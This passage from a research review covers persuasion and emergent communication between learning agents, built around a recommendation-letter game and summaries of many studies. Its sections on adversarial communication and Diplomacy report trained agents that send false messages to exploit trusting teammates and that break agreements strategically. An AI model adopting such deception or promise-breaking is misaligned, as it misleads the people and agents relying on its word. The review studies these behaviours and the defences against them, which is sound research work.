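where the sender does not know *w*. If *w* is one half, the recruiter hires only when the true probability that the student is strong is at least 2/3. The professor can then recommend at most a quarter of the weak students, and the recruiter earns 1/6 per student instead of nothing. Discounting can therefore help a receiver, but too much of it is harmful. If *w* is below 1/4, even a completely honest letter fails to persuade the recruiter, who then earns nothing.

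The benefit also depends on the sender learning how sceptical the receiver is. Pan and colleagues' sender learns this from the receiver's actions alone, and its regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than log log *T*. Ignoring constants, that is about 2.6 for a million rounds.

### The early-training trap

Early in training, neither agent has any reason to use the channel. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, show this from both sides. The receiver's expected payoff from action *a* after message *m* is

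Σ_θ P(θ | *m*) *r*(θ, *a*).

While the sender picks messages at random, P(θ | *m*) equals the prior P(θ), so this payoff is the same after every message. The sender's expected payoff from message *m* in state θ is

Σ_a ρ(*a* | *m*) *s*(θ, *a*).

While the receiver picks actions at random, this too is the same for every message.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that a receiver that has a single best action when it gets no messages should ignore messages that are nearly random. Babbling can therefore persist even after a sender starts to use the channel slightly. In Lewis's game with two equally likely states, however, agents escape babbling because as soon as one uses the channel even slightly, the other has something to learn from.

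The letter game has this problem. Without letters, the recruiter's best action is to refuse, and a 1 changes this only if the professor is at least twice as likely to send it for a strong student as for a weak one. If the professor happens to send a 1 for 55 per cent of strong students and 45 per cent of weak ones, the recruiter should still refuse everyone. The professor then earns nothing from any message and has no reason to make the letters more informative. Rewarding random choices to encourage exploration can make this worse, because it keeps the professor's messages close to random.

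Garrido-Merchán argues that a better optimiser will not help, because the agents need something that favours an informative equilibrium, such as an appropriate cost for sending messages.

But a cost can also make it harder for agents to start communicating. In a model by Cope and McBurney, two agents share all rewards, and the sender can either signal or do something else worth *u*. There are *n* equally likely states, and the receiver earns 1 for guessing the right one. A pair that never signals therefore earns *u* + 1/*n* on average, and a training method that keeps whichever version of the pair earns more will switch to signalling only if the receiver's accuracy after a signal exceeds that amount. With four states and *u* = 0.3, accuracy has to jump from 25 per cent to more than 55 per cent, so the method discards smaller improvements.

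The trap does not affect every learner. When Calvano and colleagues started their sender in complete babbling, it still learned highly informative messages. Median welfare was 0.986, where full revelation gives 1. Their receiver gives its best response immediately, and its action is a number that shifts slightly with any change in its belief. Even a slight accidental link between state and message therefore affects the sender's reward. A recruiter who can only hire or refuse doesn't respond gradually like this.

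### Rewarding agents for using the channel

Eccles and colleagues add a bonus to each agent's training objective. The sender's bonus favours messages that vary across situations but are fairly predictable within each one. The receiver's bonus is

Σ_a |ρ(*a* | *m*) − ρ̄(*a*)|,

where ρ̄ is an estimate of how the receiver would act without seeing the message. Neither bonus makes the messages useful. Their purpose is to get one agent to use the channel, so that the other has something to learn from.

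Eccles and colleagues tested the bonuses on two cooperative tasks, with 50 runs for each setting. In the first, each agent sees a different handwritten digit, the sender transmits one of 20 symbols, and the receiver must name the sum of the two digits. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but can't reach it, while its partner can reach it but would have to search for it.

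| Bonus | Digit task: runs with useful communication | Treasure Hunt: runs with useful communication |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 28% |
| receiver's only | 88% | 64% |
| sender's only | 98% | 84% |
| both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues also measured how much each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel. With the receiver's bonus, the sender's possible gain rose before the receiver's. With the sender's bonus, the order was reversed. This supports their explanation that each bonus gives the other agent a reason to learn.

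The influence bonus of Jaques and colleagues rewards the sender for changing the receiver's actions. It produced no successful runs in the digit task. Eccles and colleagues explain that the receiver can be influenced by messages unrelated to the digit the sender sees.

The bonuses get communication started but don't guarantee that it works well. In Treasure Hunt, many pairs settled on a protocol in which the sender reported only whether the treasure was in one particular tunnel, leaving the receiver to search the others.

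Eccles and colleagues warn that both bonuses could make agents easier to exploit when their goals differ. In the letter game, if the professor recommends every strong student and 60 per cent of the weak ones, following the letters lowers the recruiter's reward by about 0.07 per student. A receiver's bonus with a weight of 0.1 would add about 0.08 for reacting to the letters, so the recruiter would get more total reward by following bad advice than by ignoring it.

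Cope and McBurney suggest a different solution: mixing in messages from an outside source that already carry information. The receiver can't tell where a message came from, so it learns to respond to all of them, and the sender can then earn rewards by imitating the useful ones. In their simulations of agents that share a goal, this could help both evolutionary methods and reinforcement learning. But if most messages come from outside, the sender rarely gets to learn what effect its own messages have.

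When goals diverge, the sender can exploit the trust the outside source has earned. Suppose honest outsiders write some of the recommendation letters and the professor at first writes the rest at random. The recruiter has reason to act on a 1 once outsiders write at least a third of the letters. But if outsiders write more than half, the professor can recommend every student and the recruiter will still follow. Cope and McBurney give a similar example from biology, where harmless moths imitate the sounds of toxic ones to deter bats.

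### Learning the sender's rule from examples

A receiver can instead explicitly estimate what each message means. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender that commits to a signalling rule but doesn't announce it. The receiver learns the true state after every round, whatever action it took. It counts how often each state has followed each message, treats these proportions as probabilities and chooses the best action given those probabilities.

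The best rule from the theory of persuasion does badly against such a receiver. If the professor recommends half the weak students, a recommended student is equally likely to be strong or weak. After any odd number of recommendations, the recruiter is as likely to have seen mostly weak students as mostly strong ones, and so refuses half the time. Even with a long record, the professor earns only about 1/3 per student instead of 2/3.

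A more honest rule leaves room for error in the recruiter's estimate. If the professor recommends a quarter of the weak students, two thirds of the recommended students are strong. After nine recommendations, the recruiter has seen more strong students than weak ones with probability 0.86, and the professor earns about 0.43. With more examples, the professor's earnings approach one half.

Probine and colleagues prove a general limit on how much the sender loses. If its payoffs lie between 0 and 1, its expected loss in round *k*, compared with a receiver that knows the rule, is at most

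Σ_m √(P(*m*)/*k*) × ν(*m*)/*d*(*m*).

Here P(*m*) is how often the sender uses message *m*, and ν(*m*) measures how uncertain the state remains after that message. *d*(*m*) is the distance from the receiver's correct belief to the nearest belief at which the receiver would switch actions. Under the professor's best rule, this distance is zero for a recommendation, so the formula gives no guarantee.

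The formula also explains why rules with few messages do better. The receiver has to learn each message separately, and with more messages it sees fewer examples of each. If a sender uses *M* messages equally often and they are otherwise alike, the limit grows in proportion to √(*M*/*k*), so four times as many messages require four times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

In a family of games with *n* states, Probine and colleagues show that the sender needs a number of rounds that grows at least in proportion to *n*⁴ to get within 1/*n* of its best payoff. In comparable games without messages, where the other player only has to learn how often a leader takes each action, on the order of *n*³ log *n* rounds are enough.

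They also designed alerts for an imaginary city with 40 locations and 20 possible incidents. Visitors want to get close to the centre while avoiding the incident, and the planner wants them as far from the incident as possible. For visitors who know the planner's rule for choosing alerts, the planner's payoff under the best rule came from four messages. Under a rule designed for the hundredth round of learning, the payoff came from only two, and the visitors' best choice stood out more clearly from the alternatives.

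This conflicts with Lin and colleagues' preference for a richer set of messages, although their letter experiment did not test that idea. Probine and colleagues also keep the sender's rule fixed while the receiver learns, whereas Lin and colleagues train both agents together.

### When a trusting team gets a selfish member

Agents that have only worked with honest partners have no reason to learn distrust. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first train a cooperative team of such agents, which exchange messages with others nearby. They then replace one member with a selfish agent that maximises only its own reward, and train it while the rest of the team stays frozen. Finally, they let the team learn again.

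In the coverage task, six agents explore a grid and earn rewards for entering squares that no agent has visited. In the split version, only squares in the right-hand half count. In the path-planning task, 16 agents must each reach their own destination without any two occupying the same square. The table gives the average reward per agent.

| Task | Agents | Cooperative team | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sends messages | After the team adapts |
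|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | team | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | selfish agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | team | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | selfish agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | team | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | selfish agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

When the selfish agent sent messages, the team earned 32, 34 and 69 per cent less in the three tasks than before. Most of this loss came from the messages, since a silent selfish agent did much less damage. Sending messages more than doubled the selfish agent's reward in every task.

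Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a separate network to translate messages back into what the sender had observed. The cooperative agents' messages were truthful, while the selfish agent misreported where it had been. It had not been trained to deceive or harm the others, but it ignored their rewards, and false messages left more squares for it to claim. When the selfish agent and the team had separate areas and nothing to compete for, its messages made no difference.

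Once the team could learn again, it recovered most of its losses, and the selfish agent did worse than it had without communication before the team adapted. The deception therefore depended on receivers that couldn't learn. The selfish agent also had an unusual advantage, because gradients passed back to it through the channel. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave the case where both sides learn at once to future work, so their experiment doesn't show whether a selfish agent could find new ways to mislead a team that keeps adapting.

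### Filtering out misleading messages

A designer can add a filter instead of retraining the whole team. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021), a detector estimates how likely each message is to be malicious, and a second network tries to reconstruct what the suspicious ones should have been. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) notes that an earlier defence of this type handles only one bad message and must be trained with the correct messages and labels showing which messages are false. Its own method has a guarantee that holds even if an attacker changes up to half of the messages in any way. That kind of protection needs several senders, so it can't help a recruiter who hears from only one professor.

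*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) lets the receiver check messages against its own observations. Each message adds to or subtracts from the receiver's preference for each action, and the receiver gives less weight to messages that seem unreliable. The check works only to the extent that the receiver can observe something relevant. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's internal attention patterns to score the trustworthiness of messages and of the agents that send them.

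Filters work on messages that look wrong, but a persuasive sender may never send one. The professor's letter for a weak student is identical to the letter for a strong one, and both follow the professor's rule. The recruiter can tell how much the professor is exploiting them only from the overall proportion of weak students among those recommended.

### Receivers that look ahead

So far, the receiver has followed advice whenever it benefited immediately from doing so. A receiver that expects to meet the same sender again might refuse good advice to get better advice later. Under the professor's best rule, the recruiter gains nothing on average from hiring, so it can refuse without losing anything.

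A recruiter can gain from refusing students even if this lowers its payoff at first. If the professor recommends a quarter of the weak students, the recruiter earns 1/6 per student, compared with 1/3 under full honesty. Suppose that refusing for a while would make the professor honest from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that each student's payoff counts for 90 per cent as much as the previous one's, the recruiter would gain from refusing up to six students in a row. With the discount factor of 0.1 that Lin and colleagues used in their grid world, the recruiter would not gain from refusing even one.

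The recruiter can push a professor who learns from rewards toward honesty only if its refusals depend on how honest the letters have been. If it refused everyone, the professor would have no reason to change. A simple Q-learner that sees only the current letter can't base its response on the professor's record.

*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies how a sender should advise a receiver over many steps, as a navigation app advises a driver. The sender commits to a rule in advance, and its message depends only on the current situation. If the receiver cares only about its immediate reward, an efficient algorithm can find the sender's best rule. If the receiver looks ahead, then under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the sender's best payoff to within a fixed factor. This holds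 even when the sender's private information has only two possible values.

A receiver that looks ahead can respond differently to the same information, as an example from Gan and colleagues shows. The sender wants the receiver to pass through a middle state and finish in a final one. Giving full information in the first state attracts the receiver to the middle state. A short-sighted receiver then moves on to the final state, and the sender earns 6. A far-sighted receiver keeps returning to the first state, where the sender's information is valuable, and the sender earns only 4/3.

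The sender can do better by giving less accurate information in the first state, which makes returning there less attractive. In this example, a threat works even better. The sender reveals everything in the first state, recommends moving on from the middle one, and stops giving information if the receiver disobeys. Gan and colleagues show that an efficient method can find such a threat-based rule in general. The rule guarantees the sender as much as it could get from a receiver that plans ahead but assumes all advice is about to end.

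Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, show that much of the difficulty comes from using rules without memory. They let the sender's advice depend on the full history, which can also earn the sender more. To keep such rules manageable, the sender summarises the history as a promise of how much the receiver will earn by following its future advice. If the sender always keeps these promises, an efficient method can find a rule that earns the sender its best payoff and leaves the receiver little or nothing to gain from disobeying. The result holds for interactions with a fixed number of steps.

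These results all assume that the sender is bound by its rule. If it isn't, the receiver has to make honesty worthwhile, for instance by keeping a record of the sender's behaviour and responding to it.

### Punishing broken agreements

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022) tests a version of this in a game where seven players compete for territory and benefit from coordinating their moves. Before each turn, pairs of agents can agree either to leave each other's territory alone or to carry out specific moves. Their messages are promises about their own actions rather than reports about a hidden state.

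When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that couldn't. When agreements weren't binding, agents that broke them whenever it seemed advantageous won two to three times as often as agents that always kept them.

Kramár and colleagues then tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement with them, which greatly reduced the cheats' advantage or removed it. Others went further and punished the cheat for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the cheat's. When these punishing agents were in the majority, cheats won less often than the punishing agents did.

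Punishment is easier here than in the letter game because every player can see whether the others have kept their agreements. In the letter game, a recruiter who punished every bad hire would often punish a professor who had followed the promised rule.

Kramár and colleagues also trained a more careful cheating agent against six punishing agents. It kept its agreements until the immediate gain from breaking one rose above a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate fell below another. Training set both thresholds. The resulting agent kept more than 99.6 per cent of its agreements and won only 1 to 2 per cent more often than the punishing agents. When it did cheat, it usually waited until late in the game, and it won just over half of those games. Human players sometimes use the same strategy.

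The careful cheat still gains slightly, so the punishing agents are close to an equilibrium but not quite in one. Punishing also puts the agents that do it at a disadvantage, which grows when many players cheat. Agents that kept learning might therefore stop punishing, or start cheating themselves. Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing repeated games against the same opponents, or adding a reputation system, could make cooperation more stable, but they did not test either.

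## How does the receiver's own information change the sender's power?

In most of the letter examples so far, the recruiter's only alternative to trusting the professor was to refuse everyone and earn nothing. Suppose the recruiter can also interview students, and 80 per cent of strong students pass but only 20 per cent of weak ones. The recruiter can now earn about 0.13 per student without any letter by hiring everyone who passes, so the professor can no longer leave the recruiter with nothing.

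Outside information of this kind tends to lower the payoff of a sender that commits to a rule. Kolotilin (2015), in *Experimental design to persuade*, shows that for a receiver with two actions, the sender's payoff falls as public information becomes more precise. Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023), in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, explain that the sender could already have built any helpful extra information into its own rule.

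### The least honesty a receiver will accept

In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson test how learning agents behave in this position. At the start of each episode, the sender commits to a probability *p* of recommending the action best for the receiver rather than the one best for itself.

Let *R*_honest and *R*_selfish be the receiver's payoffs from following each kind of advice all the time, and *R*_alone its payoff without any advice. The receiver accepts if

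*p* *R*_honest + (1 − *p*) *R*_selfish ≥ *R*_alone,

so the lowest acceptable *p* is

*p*_min = (*R*_alone − *R*_selfish) / (*R*_honest − *R*_selfish),

or zero if this is negative. The sender chooses this minimum because every increase in *p* replaces some of its favourite advice with advice that pays it less.

Suppose honest advice is worth 10 to the receiver and 3 to the sender, while selfish advice is worth 1 to the receiver and 9 to the sender.

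| Receiver's payoff alone | Lowest acceptable *p* | Receiver earns | Sender earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 2/3 | 7 | 5 |

In the last two rows, the advice leaves the receiver no better off than acting alone. The receiver still benefits from having better information of its own, because this raises the payoff the sender has to match.

In the letter game without interviews, honest advice is worth 1/3 to the recruiter, advice to hire everyone is worth −1/3, and refusing everyone is worth 0. The formula gives *p* = 1/2. Both kinds of advice recommend strong students, so the professor recommends all the strong students and half of the weak ones, as in the theory of persuasion.

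Sreenivas and Larson ran 100 trials of 200,000 letters each with the bandit learners described earlier. The professor settled mainly on two rules. Under one, it recommended every strong student and 45 per cent of the weak ones. Under the other, it recommended no strong students and 55 per cent of the weak ones, which conveys the same information with the two messages swapped. On average, the professor earned 0.54 and the recruiter 0.06. Following either rule exactly would have earned them about 0.63 and 0.03, and exploration probably explains most of the difference. When the professor could adjust the rate for weak students in steps of 0.02 instead of 0.05, it had more rules to try and its average fell to 0.45.

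### Apples and diamonds

The letter game doesn't vary how much the receiver can see, so Sreenivas and Larson also used the apple and diamond grid, where the receiver wants only apples and the sender's interest shifts from apples to diamonds as θ rises from 0° to 90°. The receiver sees the squares within one step (about 10 per cent of the grid) under low visibility and within five steps (about half of the grid) under high visibility.

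At each move, the receiver chooses whether to follow the advice, using a policy learned with PPO, a policy gradient method. Otherwise, it heads for the nearest apple in sight, or moves at random if none is in sight. The sender already has the best route for each agent, so it only has to pick *p* from six values between 0 and 1.

The table gives average rewards per episode over ten trials, each with 2,000 training episodes and 100 test episodes.

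| Angle θ | Low visibility: receiver | Low visibility: sender | High visibility: receiver | High visibility: sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no sender | −20.81 | – | 11.69 | – |
| 0° | 53.72 | 53.72 | 53.67 | 53.67 |
| 30° | 45.24 | 50.31 | 48.64 | 43.05 |
| 45° | 33.24 | 49.54 | 46.59 | 32.20 |
| 60° | 11.00 | 49.35 | 43.29 | 18.16 |
| 90° | −6.26 | 47.67 | 35.34 | −3.42 |
| 180° | −6.22 | −35.38 | 31.83 | −74.83 |

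Rewards can be negative because each move that collects nothing incurs a penalty. The figures are consistent with a penalty of 0.05 per such move for both agents, in episodes of 500 moves.

With low visibility, the sender usually chose *p* = 0 and earned about 50 at every angle up to 90°, while the receiver's reward fell by 60. With high visibility, the receiver lost much less as the conflict grew, and the sender bore most of the loss. At 180°, the sender loses 1 for every apple and gains nothing from diamonds. With low visibility, the sender still steered the receiver to about 68 diamonds per episode, avoiding some of the penalties by keeping the receiver away from apples.

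### Why selfish advice can help

At 90°, the sender cares only about diamonds, which are worth nothing to the receiver. The receiver with low visibility still earned more with this sender (−6.26) than without it (−20.81). It collected only about four apples per episode without the sender, compared with about 15 apples and 69 diamonds with the sender's advice.

A receiver that sees only neighbouring squares spends most of its time moving at random, often over squares it has just left. A trip to a distant diamond takes it across new ground, where it is more likely to find an apple. This probably explains most of the gain. The diamonds themselves added about 3.4 points by avoiding penalties. Since selfish advice is better than no advice here, *p*_min is zero and the sender has no reason to be more helpful.

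The sender's power in this experiment therefore depends partly on how badly the receiver searches. Sreenivas and Larson repeated the experiment with a receiver that takes the shortest route to an apple and explores systematically when it sees none. On its own, this receiver earned −11.09 with low visibility and 22.33 with high visibility. At 90° and low visibility, the sender's average reward fell from 47.67 to 25.29, though the reward varied widely between trials.

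### Receivers that follow only some of the advice

The formula assumes that the receiver follows either all of the advice or none of it, which does not fit the results for high visibility. The runs with low visibility suggest that selfish advice is worth about 45 to the receiver at 30°, 33 at 45° and 11 at 60°. The receiver earns 11.69 alone, so the formula predicts almost no honesty at any of these angles, but the sender learned to be more honest than that. At 60° it earned 18.16, slightly less than the roughly 19.7 it would have earned by giving completely honest advice to a receiver that followed it.

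This is probably because the receiver decides at each move. It can go straight for any apple it sees and use the advice only when it sees none, so a selfish sender has fewer chances to divert it.

The recruiter who interviews students can do the same. The formula gives *p*_min = 0.7, which means the professor recommends 30 per cent of the weak students, and predicts that the professor will earn 0.53. But a recruiter who uses both sources would hire only recommended students who also pass the interview. The recruiter would then earn 0.23, and the professor only 0.31.

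The professor's best rule in this case uses two kinds of letter. The professor gives a glowing letter to 53 per cent of strong students and 7 per cent of weak ones, which makes the letter just convincing enough for the recruiter to hire these students even if they fail the interview. Everyone else gets a lukewarm letter, and the recruiter hires them only if they pass. The professor earns 0.47, compared with 0.67 without interviews, and the recruiter earns 0.13, the same as from interviews alone. A sender that can adjust only *p* cannot learn a rule like this.

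### Charging for advice

Sreenivas and Larson then let the sender ask for a share *c* of the receiver's reward. The sender proposes *p* and *c* together. If the receiver accepts, it keeps a fraction 1 − *c* of its reward, and the sender gets the rest in addition to its own reward. If the receiver refuses, it acts alone for that episode. This is a *linear contract*, which pays a fixed fraction of a reward.

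Let *S*_honest and *S*_selfish be the sender's own payoffs from the two kinds of advice. Switching from selfish to honest advice costs the sender *S*_selfish − *S*_honest and raises the receiver's payoff by *R*_honest − *R*_selfish, of which the sender gets a fraction *c*. Complete honesty therefore pays if *c* is above

*ĉ* = (*S*_selfish − *S*_honest) / (*R*_honest − *R*_selfish).

In the letter game, *ĉ* = (1 − 1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1, so no share below 100 per cent makes honesty worthwhile. Hiring a weak student gives the professor 1 and reduces the recruiter's reward by 1, so a more honest rule only moves reward from the professor to the recruiter. Contracts therefore changed little in the experiment. The professor's average rose from 0.54 to 0.55, and the recruiter's fell from 0.06 to 0.02.

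In the grid, the rewards for low visibility imply a threshold of about 0.7 at 60° and slightly above 1 at 90°. This roughly matches what the sender learned. Below 90°, it gave useful advice and asked for at least 80 per cent of the receiver's reward. At 180°, it went back to selfish advice and asked for none of the reward.

| Angle θ | Low visibility: receiver | Low visibility: sender | High visibility: receiver | High visibility: sender |
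|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6.31 | 78.49 | 20.13 | 80.95 |
| 30° | 3.44 | 83.07 | 17.45 | 70.52 |
| 45° | 5.52 | 69.26 | 20.78 | 56.67 |
| 60° | 3.76 | 50.46 | 23.55 | 34.01 |
| 90° | −3.42 | 34.78 | 20.15 | 6.47 |
| 180° | −8.37 | −33.91 | 11.26 | −55.03 |

At 0°, both agents want the same thing, and in the earlier runs the sender gave good advice for free. Charging for the advice cut the receiver's reward from 54 to 6 with low visibility and to 20 with high visibility.

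What the receiver can see for itself limits how much of its reward the sender can demand. With high visibility, the receiver gets a reward of 53.67 with honest advice and 11.69 acting alone, so it should refuse to give up more than 78 per cent. The sender could choose only multiples of 20 per cent, and it mostly asked for 60 per cent when the two agents' interests were fairly close. With low visibility, acting alone brings a negative reward, so the receiver does better with honest advice even if it gives up its whole reward. Sreenivas and Larson's derivation of the threshold sets the payoff from acting alone to zero, so it does not show this limit.

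Payments only move reward between the agents, but the combined reward was lower with contracts at every angle and both levels of visibility. At 60° and low visibility, honest advice could have raised the total from 60 to about 73, but with contracts the total fell to 54. Receivers may have rejected some offers and then searched badly alone. The sender also did worse with contracts at 90° and low visibility, even though it could have charged nothing, which suggests that the agents had not fully learned the larger game.

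Contracts have worked better for stopping agents from harming the group for their own gain. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) let selfish agents agree on binding transfers of reward that any agent could veto, and the results were close to the best possible in several environments.

### Who sets the terms

The sender's large share also depends on its right to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information Bargaining* that research on persuasion has confused this advantage with the advantage of knowing the state. If the recruiter could commit first to hiring only when the letters are completely honest, the professor would do best to write honest letters, and each would earn 1/3.

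They tested the idea by having the language model o3 play both sides of a repeated persuasion game in which neither side could earn more than 2/3. When the same side always made the offers, it earned 0.66 on average. When the sides took turns, the side whose offer was accepted earned 0.49 on average. Each average comes from only 12 runs.

The form of payment also affects how much the receiver keeps. Taking a share of the receiver's reward can't push that reward below zero, so a receiver that would earn −20.81 alone always keeps some of the benefit of good advice, whereas a fixed fee could take all of it. Luo (2025) notes in *Paying and Persuading* that if payments could go in either direction, the sender could maximize its payoff by charging the receiver the full value of complete information, then paying it to take the action with the highest combined payoff.

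In *Selling Information while Being an Interested Party*, Castiglioni, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2023) study a seller of information who also cares what the buyer does with it. One of the seller's best schemes is to take the buyer's whole budget in advance and pay money back only if the buyer follows the recommendation. The refund gives the buyer a reason to follow advice that the information alone would not justify.

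In the standard theory, an employer pays a worker whose effort it can't see. Linear contracts are simpler than other contracts but can earn the employer less. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the employer earns 3 with the best linear contract and 3.5 with the best contract overall. In the worst case, with *n* possible actions, the best contract earns *n* times as much as the best linear one. But linear contracts often give the best guaranteed result when the employer doesn't know everything the worker could do.

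All of these schemes need a way to enforce the payments. In Sreenivas and Larson's experiments, the program transfers the reward automatically. Without this automatic transfer, a receiver that had already collected its apples would have no immediate reason to pay.

### When the sender isn't bound by a rule

The receiver's own information can help the sender when messages don't directly affect payoffs and the sender can't commit in advance to a rule for choosing them. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, a policymaker chooses policy 0, policy 1 or neither. The two possible states are equally likely at the start, and the policymaker adopts a policy only if they believe the matching state is at least 60 per cent likely. Whatever the state, an adviser earns 3 from policy 0, 4 from policy 1 and 1 from neither. The adviser can earn about 3.8 on average with commitment but only 3 without it.

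Suppose the policymaker also has a private signal that is right 60 per cent of the time. Without commitment, the adviser can now earn about 3.17 on average. The adviser still earns 3 when the state is 0, but earns more when the state is 1 because the signal usually supports the adviser's message and makes policy 1 more likely.

A small change to the options reverses this result. Suppose the policymaker can also choose a policy that pays the adviser nothing, and prefers it when state 0 is at least 80 per cent likely. If the policymaker has no private signal, the adviser can still earn 3. Arieli and colleagues prove that even a very weak signal rules out payoffs near 3, although the adviser can still earn 2 in another equilibrium. They also cite Ishida and Shimizu, who show that a sufficiently accurate private signal can prevent any informative communication, even when the two sides want nearly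 the same thing.

Improving a receiver's own information can therefore leave the receiver worse off if it makes the sender reveal less. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies the same danger in other communication games where the receiver has an outside source of information.

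## Do self-interested learners come to communicate, and whom does it help?

In 2018, evidence from a negotiation game by Cao and colleagues suggested that selfish learning agents would not develop a useful language of their own. In the game, two agents with private values divide up peppers, cherries and strawberries.

Talking could help both negotiators, because they usually value the items differently. Suppose there are four peppers and four cherries. One agent values a pepper at 8 and a cherry at 2, and the other has the opposite values. If they split each kind evenly, each earns 20. If each takes all of the kind it prefers, each earns 32, but at the start neither knows what the other wants.

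Cao and colleagues gave the agents four kinds of channel:

- no channel, so that neither agent could see the other's proposals
- visible proposals
- short strings of symbols with no prior meaning, while the proposals stayed hidden
- both symbols and visible proposals

Selfish agents that could see each other's proposals learned to divide the items evenly. When they could see only each other's symbols, their behaviour never settled. Cao and colleagues concluded that selfish agents couldn't use the symbols effectively, although agents that shared their rewards could. They suggested that the game might be too competitive for selfish agents, or that such agents might need to meet repeatedly.

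### Varying the conflict

Crawford and Sobel had shown that agents whose interests partly conflict can still communicate partially, so Noukhovitch and colleagues doubted in 2021 that selfishness alone prevented communication. They set their guessing game on a circle to vary the conflict smoothly, and tested targets from 0° to 180° apart in steps of 30°.

Without useful messages, each agent loses 90° on average, for a combined loss of 180°. After about half a million training games, the best pairs did better when their targets were fairly close, but the advantage shrank as the targets moved apart. When the targets were 120° apart, hardly any information got through, and what did was erratic. At 180°, one agent loses every degree the other gains, and the messages ended up uninformative.

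Noukhovitch and colleagues sum this up by saying that agents communicate in proportion to how much they cooperate. Their measure, the total loss, doesn't quite show that, because it rises with the conflict even when the amount of information stays the same. Suppose the sender always reveals which half of the circle contains the receiver's target, and the receiver guesses the middle of that half. The receiver then loses 45° on average. The sender's average loss is 45° if the targets coincide, 65° if they are 60° apart and 115° if they are 120° apart. The total therefore rises from 90° to 110° to 160°, although the message carries one bit in each case.

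Once the targets are more than 90° apart, the sender loses more when the receiver hits its own target than when it guesses at random. This explains the breakdown at 120°, the smallest angle tested above 90°.

The experiment refuted the general claim that selfish learners can't develop a code. Condorelli and Furlan later found informative messages in simulations of the Crawford and Sobel game as well.

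### Why the first negotiator kept quiet

Noukhovitch and colleagues then tried to reproduce the negotiation result. The original code wasn't public, so they wrote their own and consulted the original team. They matched most of the results, but after several weeks they still couldn't match the one for symbols.

| Channel | Cao and colleagues | Noukhovitch and colleagues, original rules | Noukhovitch and colleagues, new ending rule |
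|---|---|---|---|
| none | second agent takes nearly everything | first agent takes nearly everything | both do badly |
| symbols | fairly even split, unstable | same as no channel | both do better than with no channel |
| proposals | even split | first agent slightly ahead | second agent slightly ahead |
| both | even split | first agent slightly ahead | second agent slightly ahead |

The 2018 result for symbols is odd even on its own, because it is hard to see why having symbols would make a one-sided division fairly even if the agents couldn't use them.

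To find out whether the agents were failing to invent a code or choosing not to share information, Noukhovitch and colleagues removed the need for a code. For each of the three kinds of item, each agent decided whether to show the other that part of its proposal. Revealing a whole proposal took only three yes-or-no choices, which is very easy to learn.

The rewards stayed the same as with symbols. The second agent tended to reveal its proposals, but the first hid everything. Hiding was in the first agent's interest because, without information, the second soon learned to accept whatever it was offered, and the first took nearly all the items. Visible proposals would have led to a nearly even split. The first agent had therefore learned to keep quiet, at least in this version of the game. The test can't show whether the 2018 agents did the same, since in that experiment the second agent won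 when neither could communicate.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed the rule for ending the game. Instead of accepting an offer, an agent had to propose exactly the same division as the other's latest proposal to make a deal. With five of each item there are 216 possible divisions, so agents that can't see each other's proposals will rarely match by chance. Both agents now did badly without a channel and earned more on average when they could send symbols, although their rewards fluctuated and the total stayed low.

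This supports the idea that communication can emerge only when both agents stand to gain. But the new rule also gave them a new shared problem: they had to name the same division. The symbols may have helped them agree on any deal at all, rather than learn what the other valued.

### Does it help to meet again?

A later game tested Cao and colleagues' suggestion about repeated meetings. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models to divide ten coins over repeated rounds. Each round, the players get different private hands from rock, paper and scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion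 to their requests. Both then see the hands and the requests, so either can catch a lie and respond to it in the next round.

Agents trained only on their own rewards told the truth about their hands, but then each claimed all ten coins, so each got five. Five coins were worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average reward of 27.5. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards gave nearly all the coins to whoever valued them more and averaged 49.9.

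The selfish agents' honesty made no difference to the outcome. In any single round, claiming everything is a player's best move whatever the other's hand is, so the receiver had no immediate use for the information and the sender had no reason to hide it. Repetition alone did not change this. The training method Advantage Alignment, which takes the partner's interests into account according to how well recent rounds have gone, raised the average to 41.6, although the agents still ended up greedy in two of its eight runs.

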